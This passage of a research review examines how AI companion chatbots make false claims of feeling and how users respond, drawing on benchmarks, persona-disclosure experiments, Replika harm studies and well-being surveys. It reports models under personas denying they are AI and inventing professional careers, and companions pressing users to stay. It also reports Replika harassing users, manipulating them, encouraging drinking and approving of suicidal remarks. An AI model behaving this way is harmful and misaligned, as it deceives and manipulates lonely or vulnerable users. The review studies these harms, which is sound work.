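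Joshi and colleagues, writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights organization, are more willing to use the term. They gathered dark patterns from earlier research on websites, games and robots, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and arrived at 37 patterns in five classes. One class, "False Social and Emotional Connection", includes attractive or cute characters, excessive agreement, and "playacting", in which a chatbot pretends to have memories, emotions or experiences. It also includes making users feel guilty, using what they have revealed to persuade them, and exploiting moments when they are vulnerable, though the researchers found no evidence that companies currently do the last of these. Their examples come from the literature, news reports and a few tests of their own, so the classification doesn't measure how common any pattern is.

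They include affection because it can make other kinds of manipulation work better. Someone who has grown fond of a companion may tell it more, stay longer or pay to keep it, even if they know it is software. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed a similar category, "relationship-based deceptive patterns".

Joshi and colleagues accept that some users want playacting, and they object mainly to making it the default. But they think chatbots should never play on users' emotions to influence their decisions.

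A therapist character can fit several categories of dishonest anthropomorphism at once. Its claim to be licensed is misleading information, its promise of confidentiality is a way of exploiting data, and its sympathy creates a false connection. The first two are a good place to start for anyone who wants to hold a company to account, because they can be checked without knowing what the model feels or what the user believed.

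The usual definition also assumes that whoever designs the pattern benefits from it. On Character.AI, a creator may write a clingy boyfriend for fun, while the company gains from the hours users spend with him. Joshi and colleagues partly avoid this problem by judging patterns from the user's side, whether or not anyone intended them. The interests of creator and company are closer on Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot, because those apps pay creators in virtual currency for making more characters and more popular ones. If their users like possessive characters as much as Character.AI's users seem to, creators there can earn a little more by writing them.

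## Measuring claims of feeling in what models say

When Rauh and colleagues counted signs of human likeness in five apps, their totals depended on what one tester happened to come across. To compare language models fairly, researchers need to send each model the same messages and apply the same definitions to the replies. Several teams have built such tests, but most cover general assistants such as ChatGPT with no character to play, so the scores may not hold for a character like Callum.

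### Lists of human-like expressions

Researchers have to decide which expressions count as human-like before they can measure how often models use them. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of expression in 395 replies collected from 50 news articles, research papers and social media posts. In each case, someone had described the system as human-like or the exchange as harmful. The types include claims to have emotions, relationships or a body, as well as less obvious expressions such as apologies, hedges like "maybe", and claims to a right to privacy.

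One type, expressions of vulnerability, covers text suggesting that a system can be hurt or afraid and so deserves moral concern. Much of what a lonely character like Callum says fits this type, which DeVrio and colleagues note earlier researchers had written little about. They also argue that denying human feelings can make a system seem more human. A chatbot that says "I've never experienced loneliness as a human does" appears to have examined its own experience and compared it with a person's. If they are right, adding a disclaimer to Callum's dialogue wouldn't necessarily make him seem less like a person.

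Because they looked for replies that somebody had found striking, their list shows the variety of human-like language but not how common each type is. They also interpreted the replies generously, since people differ in what they find human-like.

In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) studied 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public collection of conversations. They also gave 100 prompts of their own to four older OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, and added the replies. They identified 17 behaviours in five groups: simulating inner experience, relating socially, acting independently, showing an identity and expressing emotion.

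Some of the paper's definitions are very broad. It counts "I see" as a reference to a body, because seeing is a physical sense. One of its prompts told the model it had just got its dream job and asked it to describe the excitement, and the paper counted the ecstatic answer as simulated enthusiasm. A person who answered that prompt would be writing fiction. A count based on these definitions would mix figures of speech and fiction with statements a model makes about itself.

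Karami and colleagues describe an "empathy paradox", in which the behaviours that comfort people most, such as sympathy and emotional understanding, may also carry the greatest ethical risks, because they encourage misplaced trust and expectations of a relationship. They conclude that the benefits and risks are "somewhat inseparable". This is plausible for warmth in general, since a user comforted by a chatbot's sympathy has a reason to rely on it, but it is less convincing for false claims. A designer could keep lines like "That sounds exhausting", which can comfort someone without describing the speaker, and remove lines like "I'll lie awake missing you", which imply that the chatbot sleeps and has feelings.

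### A test with simulated users

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces the most detailed test, AnthroBench. It covers 14 behaviours in four categories: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building.

They first wrote 120 casual questions that invite human-like answers, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" A language model adapted each question to eight situations, including planning a trip, coping with burnout and making friends with the chatbot, which produced 960 opening messages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then simulated a human user, sent each opening message to the model being tested, and continued the conversation for five exchanges.

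The researchers collected 4,800 replies each from Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the replies, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged its own. For each reply, a judge received the definition of one behaviour, with examples that should not count, and answered yes or no to whether the behaviour was present. Each judge did this three times, and its most frequent answer became its vote. A behaviour counted as present if at least two judges voted yes. The researchers used software instead of judges to count first-person pronouns.

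All four models had similar profiles. Relationship-building was the most frequent category, followed by first-person pronouns. Only validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions as legitimate) and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every model's replies. Human-like behaviour was most frequent when the simulated user wanted friendship. These models date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly a historical baseline.

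The profiles are also relevant to the empathy paradox. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that developers encourage assistants to be friendly but train them not to mention a family or a childhood. If so, developers have already partly succeeded in making assistants warm without having them invent a personal life.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in the second to fifth exchange, so a test that sent only one message would have missed them. After a reply containing human-like behaviour, the next reply was more likely to contain it too, especially claims about inner states or a body. Some of this persistence may come from the simulated user, which had instructions to keep the conversation on its opening question. If that question was about the chatbot's childhood, for example, the chatbot would have had repeated chances to invent one.

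A five-exchange conversation is still very short compared with an evening on Character.AI. The therapist character that Hengesbach and Winters tested changed its advice only after about 60 messages. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that a Carnegie Mellon team is developing simulated conversations to study how unhealthy attachments form over time.

### How far people agree with the labels

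Ibrahim and colleagues asked human raters to label a sample of the same replies, with three people judging each one. Pairs of raters agreed 87% of the time on whether a reply claimed a personal history, but only 56% of the time on empathy, which is barely better than chance for a yes-or-no question. The judge models also had the most trouble with empathy.

Emulated empathy is much harder to count than mentions of an invented childhood. A reader can check whether a message mentions growing up in Ohio, but has to judge whether "that must have been hard" shows an understanding of someone's state. Even a reliable count would not measure how well the system had understood the user. *The Illusion of Empathy?* (Cuadra and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots could display empathy but did worse than people at interpreting and exploring a user's experience. Some chatbots encouraged users who identified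 with ideologies such as Nazism.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the 14 behaviours affect how human a chatbot seems by having 1,101 adults talk to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. They told one version in its instructions that it was sentient and had a body, emotions and personal relationships, and told the other that it had none of these. On a five-point scale of human likeness, people rated the first version 4.00 on average and the second 3.25. They were also more likely to describe the first in language that suits a person. The result supports the list as a whole, but doesn't show which behaviours made the difference, because the two versions differed in all these ways at once.

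### Scoring Callum's goodnight

Callum's message was "Goodnight. I'll lie awake missing you until you come back." The table applies Ibrahim and colleagues' definitions to it by hand.

| Category | Behaviour | Present in the goodnight? |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood | Sentience | Probably: he will be awake and missing someone |
| Personhood | Personal history | No |
| Personhood | Personal relationships | No: he doesn't name one |
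| Personhood | First-person pronouns | Yes |
| Inner states | Desires | Unclear: he seems to want the user back but doesn't say so |
| Inner states | Emotions | Yes |
| Inner states | Agency | No |
| Embodiment | Having a body | Probably: lying awake requires one |
| Embodiment | Physical movement | No |
| Embodiment | Sensory input | No |
| Relationship-building | Empathy | No: he describes his own state, not the user's |
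| Relationship-building | Validation | No |
| Relationship-building | Relatability | No: he shares no experience with the user |
| Relationship-building | Explicit reference to a relationship with the user | No: he mentions neither friendship nor romance |

Callum's goodnight message is meant entirely to express a bond, but oddly it scores nothing for relationship-building, the category that made up most of the human-like behaviour of the four general assistants. It falls under emotions, embodiment and sentience, so the behaviour typical of an assistant is a poor guide to his.

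The score also gives the pronoun "I" the same weight as "missing you", although Ibrahim and colleagues regard pronouns as fairly harmless. None of the 14 behaviours covers the words "until you come back", which put some pressure on the user to return.

### Replies to people who want a companion

The INTIMA benchmark includes a label for that kind of pressure. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built it from 53 detailed Reddit posts by people who described companionship with an AI system, most likely ChatGPT given the forum. From these posts they derived 368 messages that a user might send, including declarations of love, accounts of grief and statements that the chatbot is better company than people.

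Another language model, Qwen-3, labelled the replies. Four labels mark behaviour that strengthens companionship: excessive agreement, human-like self-description, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than human company. Another four mark behaviour that maintains boundaries, such as refusing a human role or suggesting that the user talk to other people. Callum's goodnight would probably be labelled as human-like self-description and as an attempt to keep the user talking.

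Kaffee and colleagues tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. All four produced replies that strengthened companionship more often than replies that maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 by the widest margin and Phi-4 by the narrowest. A single reply often did both. When a user said that only the chatbot truly understood them, Gemma-3's reply included a reminder that it was an AI, followed by "It really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)."

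The differences between models depended on the subject. Claude was the most likely to resist a human role when users spoke of love or friendship, but when they disclosed vulnerability, it set boundaries as rarely as Gemma-3 did. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken when users are most vulnerable. That describes Claude better than o3-mini, which set more boundaries in reply to vulnerable users. Each model answered each message once, with no earlier conversation, so the results can't show whether its boundaries would hold through a longer conversation.

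### More recent models

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) applied measures from AnthroBench and INTIMA to eight models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, and compared them with human supporters in an existing collection of emotional support conversations. All eight models scored higher than the human supporters on empathy, validation, agreement and attempts to keep the conversation going.

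Some models scored below the human supporters on human-like self-description, and others scored above them. The comparison is awkward because a human supporter who says "I felt the same when I lost my job" may be telling the truth, while the same sentence from a model would get the same label despite having no basis. Three of the eight models also served as the judges, and the high empathy scores depend on the concept that human raters agreed on least.

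In their main experiment, Kwok and colleagues tested whether what a user confided earlier affects a model's later replies. In one comparison, a simulated user moved from small talk to emotional disclosures and back to small talk, while another never disclosed anything deep. Of 38 differences in the replies of four models, 30 were still detectable after another four shallow messages, though they had become smaller. In one conversation, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and later mentioned needing to find the instructions for a project. The model advised them to stop and ground themselves if searching set off another attack. Some users would find this thoughtful and others intrusive, but the researchers didn't ask anyone how they saw it.

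Callum's reply to "goodnight" may likewise depend on what the user confided an hour earlier. A tester who sends only "goodnight" could get a milder answer.

### Checking a claim against the records

These tests count claims without checking whether they are true, though an operator can check some of them. For *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) built a companion called Lita and ran it for a month with nine of their colleagues in Japan. They compared how Lita described itself, what the nine people believed, and what the logs and code recorded.

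One statement, based on Lita's notes about itself, was that it felt itself changing and growing through its conversations. Only one of the nine agreed, and the logs also gave reason to doubt it. The mechanism that was supposed to build up Lita's picture of itself had never worked, because the software looked for spaces between words and Japanese text doesn't use them.

People had more trouble judging the memory behind Lita's replies. They could notice when a reply used something from memory, but they couldn't see what the system had discarded. They gave a middling rating to the claim that Lita understood their interests, although the system had discarded 73.6% of its observations about them.

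Nine colleagues of the developers are too few to show how users generally judge such claims. The method is still useful for determining whether "I remember" or "you've changed me" has any basis in the software. It requires the logs and code, which a platform has but users and character creators normally don't. It can't settle a claim like "I'll lie awake missing you" in the same way, because logs don't record whether a feeling occurred.

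### When the model has a person to play

A model playing Callum starts with a text that says he is 26, lonely and devoted to the user, whereas a general assistant starts with instructions to be helpful or with none. The nearest equivalent in Ibrahim and colleagues' work is the version of Gemini they told to be sentient and have a body. Those few lines increased human-like behaviour in all four categories compared with the same model without them. A platform that chose a model because it scored low on human-like behaviour as an assistant could therefore lose that advantage once a creator filled in the form.

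*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given a human persona still disclose that they are AI. Six models were given short personas, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, and asked in 20 ways whether they were human or AI. Under ordinary assistant instructions, most said they were AI almost every time. With a persona, the rate fell below 50% for most of them, and an instruction to stay in character reduced it further. When the instructions forbade the models to say they were AI, every model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time, and one replied, "No, I'm Marcus—just a regular guy."

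Professional personas have a similar effect. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 openly available models how they had acquired their expertise. Without a persona, 99.8% of replies acknowledged being an AI in some way. With a professional persona, an average of 36.2% did, ranging from 60.1% for a financial adviser to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Some models described a medical school and a surgical residency. A model playing a therapist character could therefore invent a career that the character's creator never wrote.

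Diep then added a sentence to the neurosurgeon's instructions: "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly." The share of replies that acknowledged being an AI rose from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The models evidently could identify themselves as AI, but the persona made them less likely to do so. A platform could add such a sentence to every character without changing anyone's story, although a third of the replies still didn't make the acknowledgement.

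Both studies measure whether a model admits to being an AI, not whether it claims to have feelings. Callum could pass Gausen and colleagues' test by answering "I'm an AI" when asked, then say ten minutes later that he would lie awake. Neither study gave a model a full character definition and counted how often it said that it loved, missed or understood the user, which is the most important measurement still missing for user-created characters.

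### Good roleplay and honest answers

People who build roleplaying models often want behavior that honesty tests treat as a fault. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a scoring guide for the reasoning a model writes before it speaks as a character. Reasoning scores high when the emotions in it are rooted in the character's own past, flaws and relationships, and generic sympathy counts as a serious weakness. The character should think "like a flawed character, not like an omniscient therapist". By this standard, Callum should hate goodbyes in a way particular to him, and he might lose marks for being out of character if he calmly suggested that the user call a friend.

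*The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, uses a scale from 0 to 3 to rate how fully a model takes on a role. A model scores 2 if it plays the role partly but still identifies itself as an AI, and 3 if it plays the role fully, "such as not mentioning being an AI". The scores describe behaviour without rating it as better or worse. But a developer who trained a model to always score 3 could easily be training it to fail Gausen and colleagues' test.

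Convincing roleplay doesn't necessarily make a good companion either. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 systems with a simulated user who confides more only when the system's replies earn it. Systems built for roleplay ranked near the bottom, and the most common failure across all systems was offering warmth in place of real support. In one example, a woman says she is terrified of getting married. The warmest-sounding reply calls her "sweetheart" and assures her that the fear is normal, and she stops confiding. This weakens the argument that a character needs to be immersive to help people. It is not a criticism of Callum as a character in a sad romance, where nobody expects him to be a good counsellor.

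Gausen and colleagues propose a compromise that separates a role from an identity. If a user asks "Are you my girlfriend?", the model may stay in character and say yes, but if asked "Are you a human?", it must say that it is an AI. Users who want the story can keep it, and those in doubt can find out what they are talking to. The compromise doesn't help in the goodnight example, because a user who already believes in Callum has no reason to ask.

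A fairer test of user-created characters would give several models the same character definition and vary what the user does. The simulated user would play along with the romance in some conversations, and in others would stop playing and write that their father was in hospital or that they had to sleep before an exam. Researchers could separately count the claims of feeling that continue after the user has left the story, particularly those that make leaving harder. Callum would not lose marks for claiming to be lonely during the romance, but would lose them for still pleading when the user needed to go.

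## What users' conversations and survey answers show

Simulated users can't be comforted or hurt by a chatbot's replies, so to learn how companions affect people, researchers have collected conversations that users posted or donated and asked users about their lives and beliefs. The largest collection of posted conversations comes from Replika, where the company supplies the companion. Two surveys cover adults who use Character.AI, and one of them also collected chats.

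### Conversations that Replika users posted

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Renwen Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users posted to Reddit's main Replika forum between March 2017 and March 2023, mostly as screenshots. Two researchers developed the categories by reading 2,000 excerpts and the posts that accompanied them, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the rest.

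Researchers found harmful behaviour by Replika in 10,371 excerpts, or 29.3% of those they studied. They counted a reply as harmful if it upset the user or could plausibly do damage even if nobody complained. Their paper's breakdown by category accounts for 10,314 cases.

| Category | Share of harmful cases | Behaviours in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial acts (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
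| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 18.7% | False claims about the world or about the chatbot itself |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Verbal abuse (6.4%), biased opinions (3%) |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Substance abuse (4.5%), self-harm and suicide (2.9%) |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Spying on the user, or seeming to |

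People post the exchanges that strike them, so the 29.3% isn't a rate for ordinary use. Some forum members also provoked Replika to see what it would do, for example by handing it an imaginary gun. GPT-4o may also have classified excerpts as harmful more often than people would, since the two researchers found harm in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, or 23%.

This scheme has no separate category for claims of feeling. Some count as misinformation, such as "I don't feel like an AI anymore" or a Replika pretending to be pregnant. Others count as control, such as a Replika's promise to do anything to make the user stay, or as manipulation, such as jealousy about the user's human relationships. A declaration of love that pleased the user would usually count as harmless, so the study can't show how often Replika claimed to love people.

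The infidelity cases show most clearly how a claimed feeling can start a quarrel. One Replika confessed to a crush on someone, and the user accused it of cheating. Another described having sex with others and called it "worth it!", and its user wrote, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it". No rival existed, but the user was deeply hurt, presumably because the new message seemed to betray a romance that earlier messages had established.

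Disregard was nearly four times as common as manipulation. When one user said their daughter had been bullied, Replika replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work, which made the user furious. People who go to a companion for sympathy can evidently be hurt when it fails to emulate empathy, as well as when it emulates empathy too well. A company that made its companion colder to avoid false claims of feeling might therefore receive different complaints.

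### Who starts a harmful exchange

Renwen Zhang and colleagues also asked who began the harmful behaviour and how directly the AI took part. The answers give four roles:

- As a **perpetrator**, the AI starts the harm and carries it out, for example by telling a user, "You're a failure".
- As an **instigator**, it introduces a harmful idea and encourages it or makes it seem normal. One Replika brought up smoking and said it had always thought it was cool.
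- As a **facilitator**, it joins in or helps with something the user started. When a user wanted to drink heavily, Replika replied, "It would be my pleasure to help you."
- As an **enabler**, it approves of what the user started or fails to object. One Replika responded with enthusiasm to a user's suicidal remark.

The researchers suggest using these roles to assign responsibility. Developers would be responsible for harm that the AI starts, and for missing safeguards when the user starts it. The scheme works reasonably well for Replika but leaves out the person who writes a character. On Character.AI, for example, a greeting might have a jealous husband demand to know where the user has been. The AI would count as the perpetrator, although a stranger wrote the line and the user may have chosen the character for that line.

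### Users who look after their companions

People who turn to Replika for comfort sometimes end up comforting it. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues studied emotional dependence on Replika in *Too human and not human enough* (2022), which Renwen Zhang and colleagues draw on. Laestadius and colleagues found that some users felt obliged to care for a Replika that seemed troubled. Unlike the problem of the cheating companion, this one can arise without any hostility in the exchange.

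Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) heard about similar duties when they interviewed 15 Replika users and 15 ChatGPT users for *She's Like a Person but Better*. One woman regularly backed up her chats with Replika. She reasoned that, as the partner with a body, she could do things in the world that it couldn't.

Another woman, while discussing unconditional love with her Replika, asked whether it should advise her to delete the app if it really loved her that way. The chatbot replied that it wanted to go on vacation for a week or two. She was heartbroken and begged it to forgive her, then erased the conversation from its memory, which she could not have done with a human partner. The chatbot had no vacation to take, but the threat of one affected her much as it might have coming from a person.

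### Well-being among Character.AI users

None of this shows whether people who use companions fare better or worse than others. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Yutong Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for a connection between companion use and well-being among 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these users, 237 also donated chats, totaling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

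The well-being score averaged answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging. Another seven questions measured how intensively people used chatbots, and seven more measured how comfortable they felt telling chatbots personal things, which the researchers call self-disclosure.

The share of participants who used chatbots for companionship depended on how it was measured. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described the relationship with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of those who donated chats, 92.9% included at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship. Even among people who said they mainly wanted entertainment, just over half described the chatbot in terms like "friend" or "emotional support". A survey that sorts users by whether they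 want a story or a companion will therefore misclassify many of them.

The table gives the main results under each definition of companionship, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers mean lower well-being.

| Link with well-being | Main use, by choice | User's own description | Share of donated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) |
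| Further change with more intensive use | −0.31 (−0.56 to −0.06) | 0.01 (−0.14 to 0.16) | −0.13 (−0.32 to 0.05) |
| Further change with more self-disclosure | −0.38 (−0.63 to −0.14) | −0.11 (−0.26 to 0.05) | Not estimated |

The paper calls these figures standardised, but its models have a baseline well-being score of about 4.5, so they appear to be in points on the well-being scale. On that reading, people who mainly sought companionship scored about half a point lower than others who used chatbots equally intensively. The full model, which also includes age, gender and relationship status, explains only about 14% of the differences in well-being. Well-being was also strongly linked to the number of friends and relatives people could confide in.

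Greater self-disclosure was associated with lower well-being among people who mainly wanted companionship from chatbots, but with very slightly higher well-being among those who mainly used them for something else. The coefficients imply that companionship users with an average level of disclosure scored 0.28 lower on well-being than other users. The gap grew to 0.66 at one standard deviation above average disclosure and disappeared at one standard deviation below.

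That difference is large, but it is based on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main use. When the researchers used people's own descriptions instead, they found no clear effect of disclosure. The overall link between companionship and lower well-being is better supported, since it appears under all three definitions.

The donated chats suggest why disclosure and unhappiness might go together. Of the conversations in which people revealed a great deal, 60.8% were about emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. In the researchers' paraphrase, one person remembered foster parents calling them "bad" and anxiously asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent". This person seems to have wanted such a parent despite knowing it would be imaginary.

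The study can't establish cause, partly because people who are already unhappy have more unhappiness to disclose and partly because the survey measured chatbot use and well-being at the same time. Companionship with a chatbot may lower well-being, low well-being may lead people to use chatbots, or something else, such as illness or divorce, may do both. People with fewer confidants were somewhat more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. The researchers also didn't test whether people fared worse when characters claimed to love or miss them. The result concerns companionship as a whole, so a line like Callum's goodnight might account for much of the association or none of it.

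### The same platform a year later

Following people over time can help establish which came first. For *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same lead researcher and a slightly different team surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. People who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to continue, and they later disclosed more and used them more for companionship.

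People who kept up this kind of use tended to have lower well-being at the second survey, even after accounting for their well-being at the first. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the association. The effects were small. The indirect path from early use, through continued use, to later well-being had a standardised size of 0.02 to 0.03, and early use had no significant direct link with later well-being.

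The second survey was also the only one to ask about time spent with others, so it's unclear from these data whether a user sees less of their friends because they are chatting with Callum, or chats with Callum because their friends have moved away. Nearly 63% of the original participants didn't return. Happier people and heavier users were especially likely to drop out, and the researchers could only partly correct for this.

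PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports on other research that found signs that lonely people turn to chatbots for company and that doing so makes them lonelier. The researchers urged caution because their analyses were exploratory. Such a cycle is plausible, but nobody has yet shown how strong it is or which users it affects.

### What users believe

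Whether users are deceived is a separate question from whether they are unhappy. Bangor University's Emotional AI Lab surveyed 1,009 British users aged 13 to 18. In the survey, 56% said that AI systems used for companionship can think or understand, but 77% said these systems cannot feel (Bangor University, *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions*, 2026).

The teenagers may not have taken "understand" to mean "sympathise", which would make the first figure less alarming. A teenager who asks for help with an essay and gets a relevant reply has some reason to say that the system understood. The survey answer also combined thinking and understanding. Bakir, who ran the survey with McStay, describes the teenagers as believing that these systems "understand them", which goes a little further than the reported result. Most teenagers rejected the claim that the companion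 feels anything, which is the claim most relevant to dishonest anthropomorphism. The other 23% accepted it or gave some other answer, and in a large population that is a lot of young people.

Few of them were thinking of a character like Callum. McStay writes in Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality a phrase defining the next year of AI regulation* that 78% used ChatGPT as a companion. Advice was the most common reason for using a companion, and romance and sex came last at around 5%. Teenagers who spend their evenings in a Character.AI romance might answer differently.

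Teenagers rely on chatbots even when they don't believe the chatbots have feelings. In the same survey, 53% expressed moderate to complete trust in the advice they received, and 52% had confided something important or serious at least once.

Heavy adult users are more divided. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 103 people who used Replika and 101 who used ChatGPT for more than three hours a week. When asked whether any current AI system is sentient, meaning able to have good and bad experiences, 27.2% of the Replika users said yes, compared with 8.9% of the ChatGPT users. Using Replika may have persuaded some of them, or people who already believed in sentient machines may have been drawn to it.

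In interviews, the researchers identified a pattern they call "bounded personhood," in which people feel strongly about a chatbot and treat it much like a person without accepting that it is one. A 52-year-old man described himself as married to his Replika, with a virtual child on the way, and took her for walks in the park on his phone. He also called this world "make-believe" and said he wasn't ready to believe that she had thoughts and emotions. However, about half of the Replika users interviewed thought their companion's human-like qualities were genuine.

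Most interviewees attributed the contradiction to timing. The conversation felt real while it was happening, and the doubts came when they stopped to think. It is therefore hard to tell from one survey question whether users are deceived, because filling in a questionnaire gives them a reason to stop and think. A user might truthfully answer in the afternoon that Callum has no feelings, then stay up that night because he sounds sad.

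There is less evidence about what users believe on Character.AI itself. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) reports "boundary confusion" and emotional substitution among the themes in an anonymous survey of 344 users. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the platform's Reddit forum in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* and found users acting as both performers and directors of their scenes. Users who direct a scene presumably know that it is invented. Both studies identified recurring themes, so their results don't establish what share of users is confused.

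### The report that users feel no guilt

Tom Roberts's *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds*, in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, is a philosophical argument rather than a study of users. Roberts doubts that a system without a living body could have feelings or perceptions and, much like the fiction defence, treats conversations with one as often being make-believe. A 2026 Neuroscience News article on the paper, *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, says that people become fond of chatbots but feel no guilt about wiping their memories or switching them off, which the paper did not test on users.

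Make-believe would explain why many people can easily reset a chatbot, but others may find it hard. One ChatGPT user whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed doubted that the chatbot was alive but still hesitated to delete the app, because that would feel like "killing it". The woman who erased her Replika's memory of their quarrel had pleaded with it first. Other users valued being able to turn their companion off. The same person may also feel guilty about one action and not another.

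### Reported benefits, attachment and addiction

All 15 Replika users in those interviews said it had helped their mental health, and many described immediate relief from loneliness or anxiety. A woman whose disability keeps her mostly at home valued its stability and thought it probably wouldn't reject her. A man who believed he had undiagnosed autism liked being able to talk without wearing a social mask. He also stopped looking for human partners as soon as he started using Replika, which he described as a relief, though a researcher studying social withdrawal might count it as a harm.

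These were committed users who volunteered to talk, so people who had found Replika useless or upsetting were unlikely to be among them. The Character.AI users in Yutong Zhang and colleagues' first survey gave more mixed accounts in their own words. Many mentioned emotional support, less loneliness or better moods, while others worried about excessive use, dependence and withdrawal from people.

Among the British teenagers, 67% said that companions had no effect on their friendships, 26% said they helped them make more friends, and 7% said they were replacing some. Bangor University also reports that 32% found these conversations more satisfying than those with real-life friends, while 44% found them less satisfying. Child Magazines' *How do teens really use AI companions?* describes young people who used characters to try out identities and to rewrite difficult scenes from their own lives.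 The article doesn't test whether this helped them, though rehearsing an argument with a character modelled on an annoying sister may help someone handle the next real argument better.

The same person can also experience short-term comfort and long-term harm. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study whose researchers stress that the effects depend heavily on context and that something comforting at first may not help later.

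A 2026 review of 12 studies found no proof that people form true attachments to chatbots or become addicted to them, though writers often describe troubled users as "attached" or "addicted". Psychologists generally use "attachment" to mean that someone turns to a particular figure for safety when distressed and suffers when separated from it. Heavy use counts as addiction only if the person loses control and continues despite harm. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes research in which the bond rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

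Twelve studies are too few to rule out addiction, and some Character.AI users say they have become addicted. But neither long hours nor a high intensity score is enough to diagnose addiction. A user who chats with Callum for two hours every evening could be dependent on him, or could enjoy writing with him more than watching television.

### What posts, donated chats and surveys miss

Suppose Callum sends his goodnight message to a thousand people. Most would never mention it, but a few might post a screenshot because they found it touching, creepy or funny. A researcher who collected those screenshots would see the exact words and perhaps the user's reaction, but would miss the hour of conversation before the message and the many people who read it without posting it.

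Donated chats contain much more of the conversation, but people choose whether to donate and which chats to include. Someone might share a detective story but leave out a chat in which they begged a character not to leave. In Yutong Zhang and colleagues' study, donors also had to install a browser extension, which favoured people comfortable with computers. A transcript also doesn't reveal what the user believed, since either a novelist writing a scene or someone who means it could type "I love you too, Callum".

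| Evidence | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Posted conversations | Exact words in striking exchanges, often with the user's reaction | Ordinary chats, earlier context and people who never post |
| Donated chats | Whole sessions, including dull ones | Chats the donor held back, and what the user believed |
| Surveys | Beliefs, well-being and life outside the app | Exact words, forgotten episodes and embarrassing answers |
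| Interviews | How a person makes sense of mixed feelings | How common those feelings are |

Researchers can ask people directly what they believe only through surveys and interviews, and the answers depend on what people are willing to admit. Ma and colleagues chose Reddit partly for this reason. They argued that people who know they are being studied may hide parts of an intimate relationship with an AI, while anonymous posters have less reason to. Manoli and colleagues' survey somewhat supports that concern, because Replika users reported more shame than ChatGPT users did. If people are ashamed of believing that a chatbot loves them, surveys will undercount them. Reddit could lead researchers to overcount them, since a post about falling in love with a character is more likely to attract attention than a post about not doing so.

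## Experiments on how people respond

The surveys of Character.AI users link companionship with lower well-being, but they can't show whether anything the characters wrote caused it. To test that, researchers have to randomly assign users to receive different messages. If Callum tells a random half of his users "Sleep well" and tells the rest that he will lie awake missing them, the two groups should otherwise be similar, including in how lonely they were beforehand. Several teams have run such experiments with chatbots they set up themselves, varying the chatbot's name, emotional language, reply to a goodbye or general warmth.

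### Sympathy for a chatbot that makes mistakes

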